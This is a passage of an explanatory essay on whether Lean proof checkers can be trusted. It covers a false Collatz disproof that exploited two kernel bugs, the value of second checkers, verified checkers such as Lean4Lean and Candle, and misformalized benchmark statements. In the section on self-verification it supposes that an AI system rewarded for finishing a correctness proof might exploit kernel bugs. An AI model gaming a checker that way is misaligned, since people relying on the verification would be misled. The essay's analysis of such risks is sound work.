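It isn't clear how one file came to exploit both bugs. According to de Moura, Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Breitner hypothesizes that both bugs came to light in the same month because models strong enough to find them had just become available. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) says Kumar demonstrated that the two could be exploited together, which makes the file sound deliberate. One online commenter described the file as a tongue-in-cheek part of the launch of Kumar's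 company, which uses Candle, a verified checker he helped write.

These accounts don't necessarily conflict, since someone could plan a demonstration and still be lucky with the timing. Whether the model had read the report is still unknown, and it matters more. If it had, it needed to find only one new bug, but otherwise it found two in separate programs and worked out how to combine them.

The developers added tests for the exploit to the arena, and one for a related case that Arthur Adjedj had raised. They also made the kernel check that the parameters of a nested type behave as parameters. The public website that runs Comparator now uses nanoda by default, and the developers check for new versions of it every day.

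De Moura concludes that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that people have to keep both programs up to date. Paulson compared the situation to having a spare car that had broken down along with the first. A current copy of nanoda would have caught the error, as de Moura says, but if Kumar had published the file a week and a half earlier, even the newest nanoda would have accepted it.

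### How much does a second checker help?

De Moura argued in a March 2026 blog post, *Who Watches the Provers?*, that a false proof that exploits a bug in one kernel should fail in the others, so each additional kernel makes it harder to get a false proof accepted by all of them.

How much protection a second checker adds depends on whether the two checkers tend to fail on the same proofs. Suppose each accepts one in 1,000 invalid proofs. The chance that both accept a given invalid proof is the chance that the first accepts it, multiplied by the chance that the second accepts it given that the first has. If the failures are independent, this is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. If the second checker accepts a tenth of the invalid proofs that the first accepts, it is 1/1,000 × 1/10, or one in 10,000.

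| When the first checker fails, the second also fails | Both fail |
|---|---|
| 1 time in 1,000 (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Every time (an exact copy) | 1 in 1,000 |

In the middle row, joint failures are a hundred times as common as they would be if the two checkers failed independently. The second checker is still well worth running, because it catches nine out of ten of the first one's mistakes.

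Nobody has measured this for Lean, but the bugs of 2026 give a rough idea. Public notes from Lean's developers show how nanoda handled six of the soundness bugs they fixed between July and September. It caught or didn't have five of them, including two that, as Lean's August release notes put it, "survive the export format" and so affected Comparator users who relied on the official kernel alone. It shared the sixth, the September bug in deciding whether a term is a proposition. One in six is much closer to one in ten than to one in 1,000. But six bugs are a small sample, and one in six is the share of bugs, not of the invalid proofs that exploit them.

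The same arithmetic shows why a large number of checkers can be misleading. If 36 checkers each failed independently once in 1,000 cases, the chance of a joint failure would be 1 in 10^108. That figure is not credible, because all 36 would share some mistake, perhaps in the documentation their programmers read or in the rules themselves. If that mistake caused a failure in one case in 100,000, no number of checkers could bring the joint failure rate below that. The second checker probably provides most of the benefit, and a thirty-seventh would add very little unless it worked differently from the rest.

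### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s some software engineers hoped to get very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the results. They were assuming that the programs would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

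Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a separate reference program.

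The versions were individually good, each failing on average on about 700 of the million inputs, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent, and eight failed together on two inputs. Some programmers had made the same mistake, and others had made different mistakes in the same hard parts of the problem, such as special cases in the geometry.

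In their counts, one version chosen at random failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and two failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut undetected failures by a factor of about 50. If the failures had been independent, the factor would have been nearly 2,000.

Knight and Leveson studied students writing a geometry program in the 1980s, so their numbers don't carry over to experts writing proof checkers. But their explanation, that programmers tend to make mistakes in the same hard parts of a problem, does seem to. The Collatz bug and the mistake shared by six of the arena's checkers both involved nested inductive types, one of the hard parts of Lean's logic. People who write new checkers also tend to read the same guide, consult the official code when the guide is unclear and run the same tests, whereas Knight and Leveson told their programmers not to discuss the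 project with one another. Getting help from the same AI model could be another source of shared mistakes.

When two programs are wrong on the same input, the error is harder to detect in proof checkers than in Knight and Leveson's programs. Each of Knight and Leveson's programs produced 241 yes-or-no values for every input, so two programs could both be wrong and still disagree, and anyone comparing their outputs would notice. A proof checker gives a single verdict, so two checkers that are both wrong about an invalid proof both accept it, and their agreement looks like confirmation.

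### Deliberate search for a joint failure

Knight and Leveson chose their inputs at random, and a figure like one in 10,000 makes sense only for cases that arrive more or less by chance. But the checkers are public, so someone who wants a false proof accepted can run them privately as many times as necessary and submit only a file that passes them all.

Even blind trial and error raises an attacker's chance of fooling both checkers. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of fooling both, 10,000 separate attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the checkers are truly independent and the chance per attempt is one in a million, the same number of attempts has only about a 1% chance of at least one success. An attacker who understands the code can have a much higher chance of success in either case.

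Two unrelated bugs can't always be combined into an exploit that passes both checkers. Suppose one checker wrongly accepts a faulty step X, and another wrongly accepts a different faulty step Y. The second checker rejects a proof that uses X, the first rejects a proof that uses Y, and both reject a proof that uses X and Y. A second checker works best in this situation, which is probably the usual one.

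The Collatz bug was more dangerous than a misjudgment of one particular kind of expression, because Lean's kernel ignored everything in a certain position. An attacker could therefore put whatever would fool the other checker there. The Lean Language Reference makes this point when it attributes the joint exploit to "the nature of this bug". An attacker who has found a gap like this in one checker may need only a suitable bug in the other to fool both.

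Assuming independence then badly overstates the difficulty of an attack. For failures that happen by chance, we multiply two small probabilities and get a tiny one. But an attacker who can combine bugs needs roughly the effort of finding the first bug plus the effort of finding the second. Stérin's AI search in March 2026 took about three days of computing to break nanoda, among other checkers. If that is typical, a second checker might add days to an attack rather than make it a thousand times harder, as the multiplication suggests. Now that developers and AI models have removed the easier bugs, finding one should take longer.

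People who check proofs also have an advantage, because an exported proof can't change after its author hands it over. Anyone can check it again after a kernel gets a fix, or try it on a checker the author didn't prepare for. The false Collatz disproof lasted three days. In mathematics, an error like that does limited damage even if it takes three years to correct. But a later check comes too late for someone who relies on the proof to decide whether to run a program tonight.

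A second checker is also worth choosing for how much it differs from the first, not only for its score. An arena entry called ind-models appears to use Breitner's method of building inductive types out of a few basic ones. It rejects all 97 invalid proofs and accepts all 150 valid ones, at about the same speed as the official kernel. Because it handles inductive types, the feature where the Collatz bug was, in a different way, it is less likely than a port of the official code to have a bug in the same place.

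## Can a proof checker itself be proved correct?

A second checker catches only the mistakes it doesn't share with the first, and a test catches only the kind of error its author had in mind. A proof that a checker is correct would cover every input, including those nobody has tried. Several groups have written such proofs and checked them by computer, but they prove different things, because "this checker is correct" combines three claims:

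- The logic is consistent, so its rules never lead to a proof of `False`.
- The checker is faithful to the logic, which means that its source code accepts only what the rules allow.
- The compiled program does what the source code says.

Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Martin-Löf's type of all types led to a contradiction even when implemented correctly. The bug behind the false Collatz disproof meant that Lean's kernel did not implement its logic correctly. The overflowing counter in Lean's runtime could have affected a checker written in Lean even if its source code was flawless.

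### What Gödel's theorem rules out

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent formal system can prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and has rules a program can check. This result, his second incompleteness theorem, applies to Lean's logic. We can write the statement "Lean's rules never lead to a proof of `False`" in Lean, but if it is true, Lean's logic can't prove it.

Even if Lean could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent.

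John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, ran into this limit in 2006 when he tried to verify HOL Light in itself. He instead proved two related results, each using a logic stronger than the one it proves consistent. HOL Light's logic can prove the consistency of a version of itself that lacks the axiom that an infinite set exists. With a stronger axiom about infinite sets added, it can prove the original logic consistent.

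A relative consistency proof shows that if one system is consistent, then so is another. It usually does this by showing how to turn any proof of `False` in the second system into a contradiction in the first. This helps if people have better reasons to trust the first system, as most mathematicians do with set theory.

Gödel's theorem does not limit proofs that a checker follows its rules. A checker can correctly follow inconsistent rules, so such a proof doesn't show that the rules are consistent. It therefore makes sense to verify a Lean checker in Lean.

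### Is Lean's logic consistent?

Carneiro's consistency proof, from his 2019 master's thesis, starts from ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. It shows that Lean's type theory is consistent if, for every natural number n, ZFC remains consistent when we add the axiom that n inaccessible cardinals exist. An inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that we can't reach by taking all subsets of a smaller set, or by combining smaller sets when the number of sets is also smaller.

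Lean needs these cardinals because of its universes. If types are sets, a universe such as `Type` must be a set of sets, and it must contain every new type we build from the types inside it. The sets below an inaccessible cardinal form such a collection. In Carneiro's model, `Prop` has two members, one for false propositions and one for true ones. `Type` contains the sets below one inaccessible cardinal, `Type 1` those below a larger one, and so on. Each proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these cardinals.

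Werner's 1997 paper gives the other direction, that set theory with these cardinals is consistent if Lean's type theory is. The two systems are therefore equiconsistent, but this does not rule out their proving false statements. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, give the example of adding to ZFC the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". By Gödel's theorem, the resulting theory is consistent if ZFC is, so it is equiconsistent with ZFC even though it proves something false.

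They ask what a mathematician should conclude if Lean accepts a proof of the twin prime conjecture. Knowing that Lean is consistent wouldn't be enough, so they prove a stronger result about second-order arithmetic, a language for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A statement in this language can be proved in Lean exactly when it can be proved in ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Anyone who accepts this set theory should therefore also accept theorems about twin primes proved in Lean. The result doesn't cover statements about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, which second-order arithmetic can't express.

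This account has some gaps. Bresolin and Mamino use Carneiro's 2019 description of Lean's rules, which doesn't cover what Lean 4 added. Carneiro expects the new rule for structures to be harmless. He has also found an error in his thesis's argument that if an expression has two types, those types must be equal. The argument sorted facts about types into numbered levels and assumed that substituting a fact from level i into one from level j gives a fact at the larger of the two levels, but the result can be as high as level i + j. According to *Lean4Lean*, the consistency proof still holds because the model can be constructed without this argument.

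An error that went unnoticed in a handwritten proof is a good reason to want a machine-checked one. *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (POPL 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, nobody had formalized the proof that Lean's rules are sound in the set-theoretic model.

### How much of Lean4Lean is verified?

To prove theorems about lean4lean's code, Carneiro defined a simplified version of Lean's language, with six kinds of expression and 13 rules for when an expression has a certain type or equals another. The checker works with 12 kinds of expression, so he also defined a translation from these into the simplified language. For example, the checker stores the number 5 as a numeral, and the translation turns it into zero with the successor operation applied five times.

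He then specified what the checker's functions should do and has proved that many of them meet their specifications. For example, if the function that compares two expressions returns "equal", the 13 rules must imply that the expressions' translations are equal. The specification requires nothing when the function returns "not equal" or stops without a result, because failing to accept something can't produce a false theorem.

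A Lean proof checker must sometimes stop without finishing, because Lean's rules allow calculations that never end. Lean4lean reports an error if it reaches 1,000 nested calls, a limit high enough for it to check all of Mathlib.

Carneiro has verified the main body of the type checker, including the four central functions on which the rest depend. The largest missing piece is the code that adds a new definition or theorem to the environment. The proof so far shows that lean4lean checks expressions correctly against a fixed set of earlier definitions, but every real proof file adds new ones. Carneiro also hasn't verified anything to do with inductive types, or fully specified what a valid inductive type should add to the logic. Inductive types were still missing from the proof after the Collatz bug turned up in that part of Lean. The proof also depends on the claim about expressions with two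 types, which is now a conjecture.

The project is unfinished, but it has already found a soundness bug. Lean attaches a 64-bit record to each expression so that the kernel can quickly look up common facts, such as whether the expression contains any variables. If a number was too big for its place in the record, Lean printed an error but continued with a record full of zeros, so the kernel treated the expression as having no variables.

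*Lean4Lean* describes how to exploit a version of this bug. The exploit wraps a universe level u in about 17 million operations that leave its value unchanged. The record overflows, so Lean treats the expression as a constant that doesn't depend on u. This implies that all universe levels are equal, so `Prop` equals `Type`. The natural numbers would then be a proposition, and Lean would treat 0 and 1 as equal because both would be proofs of it. Carneiro found this while trying to prove the function correct, not by testing it. When the proof failed, he worked backwards to an exploit.

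Lean now crashes in this situation, which prevents the exploit but leaves a problem in the verification. Lean's definition of the function still implies that its result is always below 2²⁰, whereas a correct function would sometimes return more. Carneiro's proof assumes that the function is correct, which contradicts the definition. Anything follows from a contradiction, including the correctness of lean4lean. The proof is therefore not yet conclusive, but it is still informative because the inputs that cause the contradiction make the program crash and the rest of the argument doesn't exploit them.

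Lean4lean closely resembles the official C++ kernel. This is a drawback in a second checker, but it is useful here because a bug that Carneiro finds while verifying one program often exists in the other. For instance, lean4lean has to check that a definition named `Nat.add` behaves like addition before using fast arithmetic in its place. The version of the official kernel that Carneiro compared it with didn't check this, though an attacker could exploit the omission only by replacing Lean's most basic file.

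### Con-leche and metalean

De Moura reported a proof that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which establishes both consistency and part of faithfulness. The theorem doesn't rule out con-leche accepting something that Lean's official rules forbid, provided it doesn't lead to a contradiction. The result is compatible with Gödel's theorem because de Moura assumes that set theory is consistent.

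A model rules out a proof of `False`. To conclude that a particular theorem is true, we also need the model to give its terms their usual meaning. For example, `Nat` must stand for the ordinary whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino worked on this same gap between consistency and truth.

A theorem like this also doesn't guarantee that the checker is useful, since a checker that rejected everything would satisfy it. Con-leche accepts Mathlib and gave no wrong verdicts in the Lean Kernel Arena, though it declined nine tests, including two small ones about local definitions and a file of more than 800 megabytes.

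Three other entries, two in Rust and one in assembly language, look like translations of con-leche. They have similar names, decline the same nine tests (one declines a tenth), and are the only checkers besides con-leche that accept a certain corner case. Con-leche's proof covers a translation only if someone also proves that the translation gives the same verdicts.

The Arena records what checkers accept, not what people have proved about them, but a wrong verdict can rule out some theorems about a checker. Two versions of metalean, another checker written in Lean, accept four and five invalid tests, all about nested inductive types. So there can be no valid proof that these programs, as they run, accept only what Lean's rules allow for such types. A narrower theorem about another part of metalean could still be true.

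### MetaRocq

MetaRocq, formerly MetaCoq, is a verified type checker for Rocq, written in Rocq by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues. Carneiro first built a checker with all of Lean's features and left many of the proofs for later. The MetaRocq team has proved more about its checker, but that checker has fewer features.

The MetaRocq team has proved that its checker accepts only well-typed terms and that it is complete, meaning it accepts all of them. Lean can't have a complete checker, because no program can always decide whether two terms are equal under Lean's rules. The MetaRocq team has also verified erasure, a step that removes types and proofs from a program before compilation. The team found a bug in Rocq while proving that unused variables can be dropped from a typing argument.

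The correctness proof assumes that every calculation in Rocq's logic eventually stops. This assumption implies the logic is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem Rocq can't prove the assumption itself. The proof also assumes that the termination check for recursive functions is right, although that check has been a source of soundness bugs.

According to the 2026 version of *Lean4Lean*, MetaRocq can't yet check Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features that the library uses. One is eta-conversion, which treats a function f as equal to the function that takes x and returns f x. The other is template polymorphism, which lets a single definition, such as that of lists, work in several universes. Work on eta-conversion is under way.

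### Milawa's eleven checkers

Jared Davis built Milawa for his 2009 doctoral thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. It has a simple logic without quantifiers and a kernel of about 2,000 lines in the programming language Lisp. A checker that accepts only the smallest steps is easy to trust, but it makes proofs enormous. Davis therefore built a chain of eleven checkers, each of which accepts larger steps than the one before:

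1. The first checker accepts only the basic rules of the logic.
2. Davis wrote a second checker that can also take common steps of propositional logic all at once.
3. He then proved that whenever the second checker accepts a proof of a statement, a proof of the same statement exists using only the basic rules. The first checker checked this argument.
4. Milawa switched to the second checker, which checked the corresponding argument about a third.

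Later checkers add case splitting and rewriting, and the eleventh also adds induction. Someone who trusts the first checker and the code that makes the switch doesn't need to read the other ten. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent this, because Davis uses Milawa to prove only that the larger steps add no new theorems, not that its logic is consistent. If the basic rules were inconsistent, all eleven checkers would be too.

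Magnus Myreen and Davis dealt with that possibility in 2014, using the proof assistant HOL4. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, which let them prove Milawa's logic sound. They also proved that the 2,000-line kernel follows the logic and runs correctly on a verified Lisp runtime of about 7,500 lines of machine code. Their final theorem is that Milawa prints only true theorems when it runs on this runtime. Few people use Milawa today, but the project showed that one proof can cover the logic, the kernel and the runtime.

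### Replacing inductive types with simpler constructions

Inductive types are the largest gap in Lean4Lean's verification. We can build each inductive type from simpler ones and have a checker confirm the result, instead of proving that the complicated code for inductive types is correct.

Bresolin and Mamino encode the natural numbers as a W-type, a type of trees in which the kind of each node determines how many branches it has. A "zero" node has no branches and a "successor" node has one, so the number 2 is a successor node, followed by another, followed by a zero node. Bresolin and Mamino show that these trees match Lean's `Nat` one for one, and that every statement of second-order arithmetic holds for one version exactly when it holds for the other. Carneiro's thesis reduces all the inductive types it covers to W-types and a few simple constructions, so his set-theoretic model only has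 to interpret those.

Nested types need more steps. Suppose the constructor of a type `Tree` takes a list of trees. We can translate it like this:

1. Replace "list of trees" with a new type, `Forest`, defined together with `Tree`. A forest is either empty or a tree followed by another forest.
2. Merge `Tree` and `Forest` into one family of types with a label that says which of the two we mean.
3. Build that family from simpler types, such as W-types.
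4. Prove that the result has the constructors and the induction principle that the author asked for.

Lean 3 reduced nested types to simpler ones outside the kernel, and Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed. In July 2024, Breitner suggested moving it out again (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024). Two years later he announced the tool that builds inductive types from five basic ones.

An older objection is that this doesn't reduce how much must be trusted. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a user named Chris B argued that a kernel has general rules for inductive types, and that anyone who trusts those rules for a few basic types has already accepted the underlying theory. That is right if the kernel keeps its general code for inductive types. But a checker with the basic types built in can omit that code, and the soundness bugs of 2026 show that omitting it would remove a real risk. The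 translation program could also be wrong, but then step 4 would normally fail, and the author would get an error message instead of a proof of `False`.

Chris B also warned that building complicated types by machine has drawbacks, as experience with Lean 3 had shown. If the Arena entry ind-models uses Breitner's tool, as it appears to, its assurance comes from a separate proof for each inductive type in a file, not from one general theorem about its own code.

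### Candle, verified down to machine code

Lean4lean and con-leche both run on Lean's own compiler and runtime, which nobody has verified. Oskar Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Thomas Sewell closed this gap for HOL Light. In 2022 they presented Candle, a version of HOL Light with a single correctness theorem that extends to the machine code. It says that every fact Candle exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic that HOL Light uses. They proved it in HOL4, in several stages:

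1. They interpreted higher-order logic in set theory and proved that each inference rule leads from true statements to true statements.
2. They proved that the functions in Candle's kernel follow those rules.
3. They turned these functions into a program in CakeML, a dialect of ML, and proved that the program computes the same results.
4. They proved that no code a user types in can create a theorem without going through the kernel.
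5. They applied the correctness theorem for the CakeML compiler, which says that the machine code behaves as the CakeML program should.

The fourth stage addresses Makarius Wenzel's concern that HOL Light's kernel is safe but the language around it isn't. Users type in definitions and tactics as they work, so Candle has to compile new code while it runs. To do this it contains the CakeML compiler, which the correctness theorem also covers.

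Several assumptions remain:

- Set theory has a model strong enough to interpret higher-order logic. HOL4 uses the same logic as Candle, so by Gödel's theorem it can't prove this outright.
- HOL4 checked the correctness proof properly.
- The formal definitions of higher-order logic and of the CakeML language say what their authors intended.
- The mathematical model of the processor's instructions matches the real processor.
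- The operating system loads the program correctly and doesn't alter its memory, and the small amount of unverified code that handles input and output behaves as assumed.

Candle may also run out of memory. The theorem allows it to stop early in that case, but not to export something false.

Candle can't check a Lean proof unless someone translates it into higher-order logic, which has no direct counterpart to many of Lean's types. A Lean checker with the same guarantee would need either a verified compiler for Lean or a version of the checker in a language that already has one.

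### Who checks the correctness proof?

All these correctness proofs are too long to verify by hand, so another proof checker has to check them. If that checker also needs a proof of correctness, we seem to have an infinite regress.

The objection is strongest when a system verifies itself. If Lean's kernel has a bug that lets it accept false theorems, it could accept a false theorem about the checker lean4lean. This does harm only if lean4lean contains a mistake and its correctness proof uses a kernel bug at the step that would otherwise have exposed the mistake. The soundness bugs found in 2026 mostly needed deliberately constructed input, so an honest author is unlikely to use one by accident. An AI system rewarded for finishing the correctness proof might do so more often.

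Other programs can also check the correctness proof. The Lean Kernel Arena's tests include a 669-megabyte file named con-leche, which presumably contains that checker and its proof. Of the Arena's 36 entries, 27 accept the file, including the official kernel and nanoda. Many of these entries share code, so this amounts to far fewer than 27 independent confirmations, but it is better evidence than con-leche checking its own proof.

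Verifying a checker in a different proof assistant gives more independence, as with Milawa and Candle, which were verified in HOL4. A soundness bug in Candle could let a false theorem through only if HOL4 had wrongly accepted the proof that Candle is sound. Bresolin and Mamino suggest something similar for Lean. Formalizing Carneiro's model in Isabelle/ZF, a version of Isabelle based on set theory, would give a verified Lean kernel there and a way to translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set theory. Alexander Krauss and Andreas Schropp built a comparable translator in 2010, from Isabelle's higher-order logic to Isabelle/ZF.

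In practice the regress stops at things people accept for reasons other than formal proof. They accept the axioms of set theory because mathematicians have studied them for a century, HOL4's kernel because it is fairly small and experts have read it, and a model of a processor because they can test it against real chips. These reasons can be mistaken, but a formal proof can't remove the need for them.

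A correctness proof reduces how much people have to read to trust a checker. They can read a specification, such as Lean4Lean's 13 rules and the definitions around them, instead of thousands of lines of code full of caches and shortcuts. This is a big improvement as long as the specification is complete, but the specification for Lean's inductive types isn't complete yet.

The benefit also grows with use, because one correctness proof covers every proof the checker will ever accept. A correctness proof also makes the checker easier to improve. Developers usually have to choose between a simple kernel and a fast one, but if they can prove that a shortcut never makes the checker accept a proof it would otherwise reject, they can add it without asking users to trust more code. Carneiro plans to use Lean4Lean to justify future changes to Lean's kernel in this way.

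## Does the checked statement say what its readers think it says?

A verified checker can still certify a theorem that nobody meant to prove, so Pollack also asked, "What theorem is it?" A misformalization is a formal statement that differs from the claim its author meant to express.

### Four kinds of misformalization

A formal statement may leave out a hypothesis that mathematicians take for granted. For example, a continuous function on the closed interval from a to b has a largest value only if a ≤ b, since otherwise the interval is empty. Without that condition, the formal statement is false. An omission can also make a statement too easy to prove. Suppose a problem asks for a number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways, such as 1729. If the formal version doesn't require the two ways to differ, 2 is a solution, because 1³ + 1³ can be counted twice.

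In 2025 Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, solved a formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the problem Erdős had intended, but nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, 2026).

Hypotheses can also contradict each other, and then any conclusion can be proved from them. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, had to express that N is the smallest period of a sequence, the smallest number of steps after which it repeats. The formal statement required that no number below N be a period. But every sequence repeats after zero steps, so no positive N meets this requirement.

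Library conventions cause a third kind of mismatch. A Lean function must return a value for every input of the right type, so Mathlib assigns values where a textbook would leave the expression undefined.

| Expression | Value in Lean |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 | 0 |
| 2 − 3, for natural numbers | 0 |
| The square root of −1, for real numbers | 0 |
| The sum of a divergent series of real numbers | 0 |

These conventions don't make Lean inconsistent, and they save mathematicians from proving that a divisor isn't zero every time they write a fraction. But they can make a statement trivially true. An engineer who wants to say that a program stays within its memory limit might write `limit - used ≥ 0`. For natural numbers, this is true of every program, including one that has used ten times its limit.

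A definition may not match its name. Suppose a programmer defines `CorrectSort f` to mean that the output of `f` is always in increasing order. A function that discards its input and returns the empty list satisfies this definition, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same elements as the input. Someone who reads only the name would not notice the omission.

A statement that claims too little is more dangerous than one that claims too much, because its proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look at it again. When a statement claims too much, people often discover the error by trying to prove it and failing.

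### The June 2026 audit

Researchers test learned provers, which are AI systems trained to produce formal proofs, on benchmarks, which are sets of formal statements to prove. Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five of these benchmarks and wrote seven checking programs that run inside Lean. One searches for concrete values that disprove a statement, another for contradictory hypotheses, and a third for axioms and unfinished proofs. The others mostly look for risky patterns. For example, when a statement contains a division, one of them tries to prove that the divisor can't be zero and reports a finding only if it can't.

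The audit covered 13 released versions of the five benchmarks. In the table, a certified finding is one with a machine-checkable certificate of the defect.

| Benchmark | Versions | Problems | Findings | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
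| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

The total of 4,833 counts findings, not wrong statements. The same problem can appear in several versions, one statement can produce several findings, and many findings are warnings about a division or subtraction that may be harmless. The certified findings are more serious, but about half of them (199) come from ProverBench's use of axioms, which a prover could cite instead of proving anything. Another 79 findings across the benchmarks are counterexamples.

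The full version of FormalMath has 141 certified findings among its 5,560 problems, so at most about 2.5% of its statements have a certified defect. The true share of misformalized statements could be much higher, because these programs can't check whether a well-behaved statement matches the original problem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare 92 formal statements with the original problems. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the known errors, but only about a quarter of its warnings were correct. Newer models may do better.

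People also find this comparison hard. One of the audit's examples of a missing hypothesis is a textbook exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise asks for a subspace that meets the null space of T only at zero and has the same image under T as V does. The Lean version doesn't require V to be finite-dimensional. The audit calls that condition essential, but the Lean version is true without it and is more general than the exercise. Lean has the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space is what the exercise asks for.

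Defective statements can raise or lower benchmark scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were unprovable as written. The provers DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B had solved none of the originals but solved three and two of the corrected versions, respectively. Repairing ProofNet statements that were weaker than the original problems lowered the provers' pass rates. A benchmark can have both kinds of defect, so its overall score may look reasonable while many individual results are wrong.

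False statements in a benchmark matter more as provers improve, because when a prover has solved 97% of the statements, the remaining 3% may all be false. Strong provers can also find these errors. The AI agents in *Maestro* (2026) proved 22 benchmark statements false, 11 of them in a benchmark about verifying programs. Most of the errors were introduced in formalization, but one statement was already wrong in the research paper it came from.

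### When the text misleads

A reader can also misread a statement that its author got right. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so it can prove both that 1/2 = 0 for natural numbers and that 1/2 ≠ 0 for real numbers. Lean normally hides the types of numbers, so it displays these theorems as `1 / 2 = 0` and `1 / 2 ≠ 0`.

Freek Wiedijk called this kind of problem Pollack-inconsistency. A system passes his test if it can read back any formula it prints and get the same formula. Lean fails here because it reads `1 / 2 ≠ 0` on its own as a claim about natural numbers, and that claim is false. Wiedijk showed that many proof assistants failed the test, and he argued that a small change to their printing code would fix the problem. For example, a system could read back each formula before displaying it and add detail if the result differed from the original. Lean can display the types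 of numbers, but a reader has to know when to turn that option on.

Readers can also misread what an author types. In one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, f is a power series whose coefficients are all 0 or 1, and the task is to prove that f(1/2) is irrational given that f(2/3) = 3/2. The Lean version in the benchmark PutnamBench ended with `Irrational (f 1/2)`, which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Infinitely many coefficients must be 1, so the series for f(1) diverges and Lean gives it the value 0. Half of 0 is rational, so the formal statement is false, and *Maestro* lists it among the 22. Lean would have displayed the expression as `f 1 / 2`, with spaces that make the mistake easier to see.

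### Fermat's Last Theorem in one line

Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, but its statement fits on one. In Lean the theorem can be written like this:

`∀ n x y z : ℕ, n > 2 → x > 0 → y > 0 → z > 0 → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n`

To check what the statement says, a reader needs to know only what the natural numbers, addition, powers and a few logical symbols mean. The statement contains no subtraction or division, so the conventions about undefined values don't affect it. All its definitions come from Lean and Mathlib, which thousands of people use.

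Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people at the company wrote the one-line goal and AI agents wrote all the other mathematics. The team then checked the goal by deriving Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from it, and by using Comparator to confirm that the proof matched a reference file that imports only Mathlib.

The agents wrote some false intermediate statements. On the last day, for example, one agent approved a lemma after arguing that it was true, but another found a counterexample by working out a case. The platform they used, which *Prove2Me* (2026) describes, lets agents submit disproofs as well as proofs.

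A reader who cares only about the final theorem doesn't need to check whether the agents caught every mistake of this kind. The kernel won't accept a proof of a false intermediate statement, and if a statement is true but too weak, the next step that relies on it fails. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Kevin Buzzard takes the proof's many layers as a sign that AI-written formalizations are "now robust enough to be built upon". No later step in the proof relies on the final statement, so people have to read it themselves.

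The argument doesn't cover intermediate results that someone wants to use elsewhere. The proof includes theorems by Mazur, Ribet and others only in the cases it needs. Its definition of semistability, a property of a curve, refers to one chosen equation out of the many that describe the curve. This was enough to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but the project's documentation warns against citing any of these results as a formalization of the general theorem.

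### Statements that need new definitions

The formal statements of most research results are harder to read, because Mathlib doesn't yet have all the definitions they use. Problems submitted to Lean's leaderboard for AI formalization are supposed to need at most about a page of setup beyond Mathlib. A large project can need far more, and a mistake in any definition the statement uses can change what the theorem means.

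Software can at least find the definitions a reader has to check. The tool in *MechAlign* (2026) collects every definition that a theorem's statement depends on, stopping when it reaches Mathlib or Lean's core libraries. For the line about Fermat's Last Theorem, it would find almost nothing. *Lean Atlas* (2026) shows similar dependencies on an interactive map, where people can record which definitions they think are right.

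Some authors assume the facts they need from a missing theory instead of building it. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) turns facts that Mathlib can't yet express into named hypotheses of the theorem, each with a note giving the informal statement it stands for. The kernel then certifies only that the conjecture follows from these hypotheses, which don't appear in Lean's axiom listing.

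OpenAI's ten results of August 2026 show that much work can remain even when there are few statements. They include a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about groups and certain algebras built from them, and a theorem about players of a game who share quantum entanglement. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people wrote them up with the model's help, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. The write-up has 249 pages, but the Lean files have only twelve main statements, which OpenAI labelled "agent-reviewed", as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out.

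Twelve statements are far less to read than 249 pages, but each depends on the definitions it uses. To understand the theorem about quantum games, a reader has to check how the Lean files define a game, a strategy and shared entanglement. If the definition of a strategy left out some that real players could use, the theorem's limit would cover only players who don't use them, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

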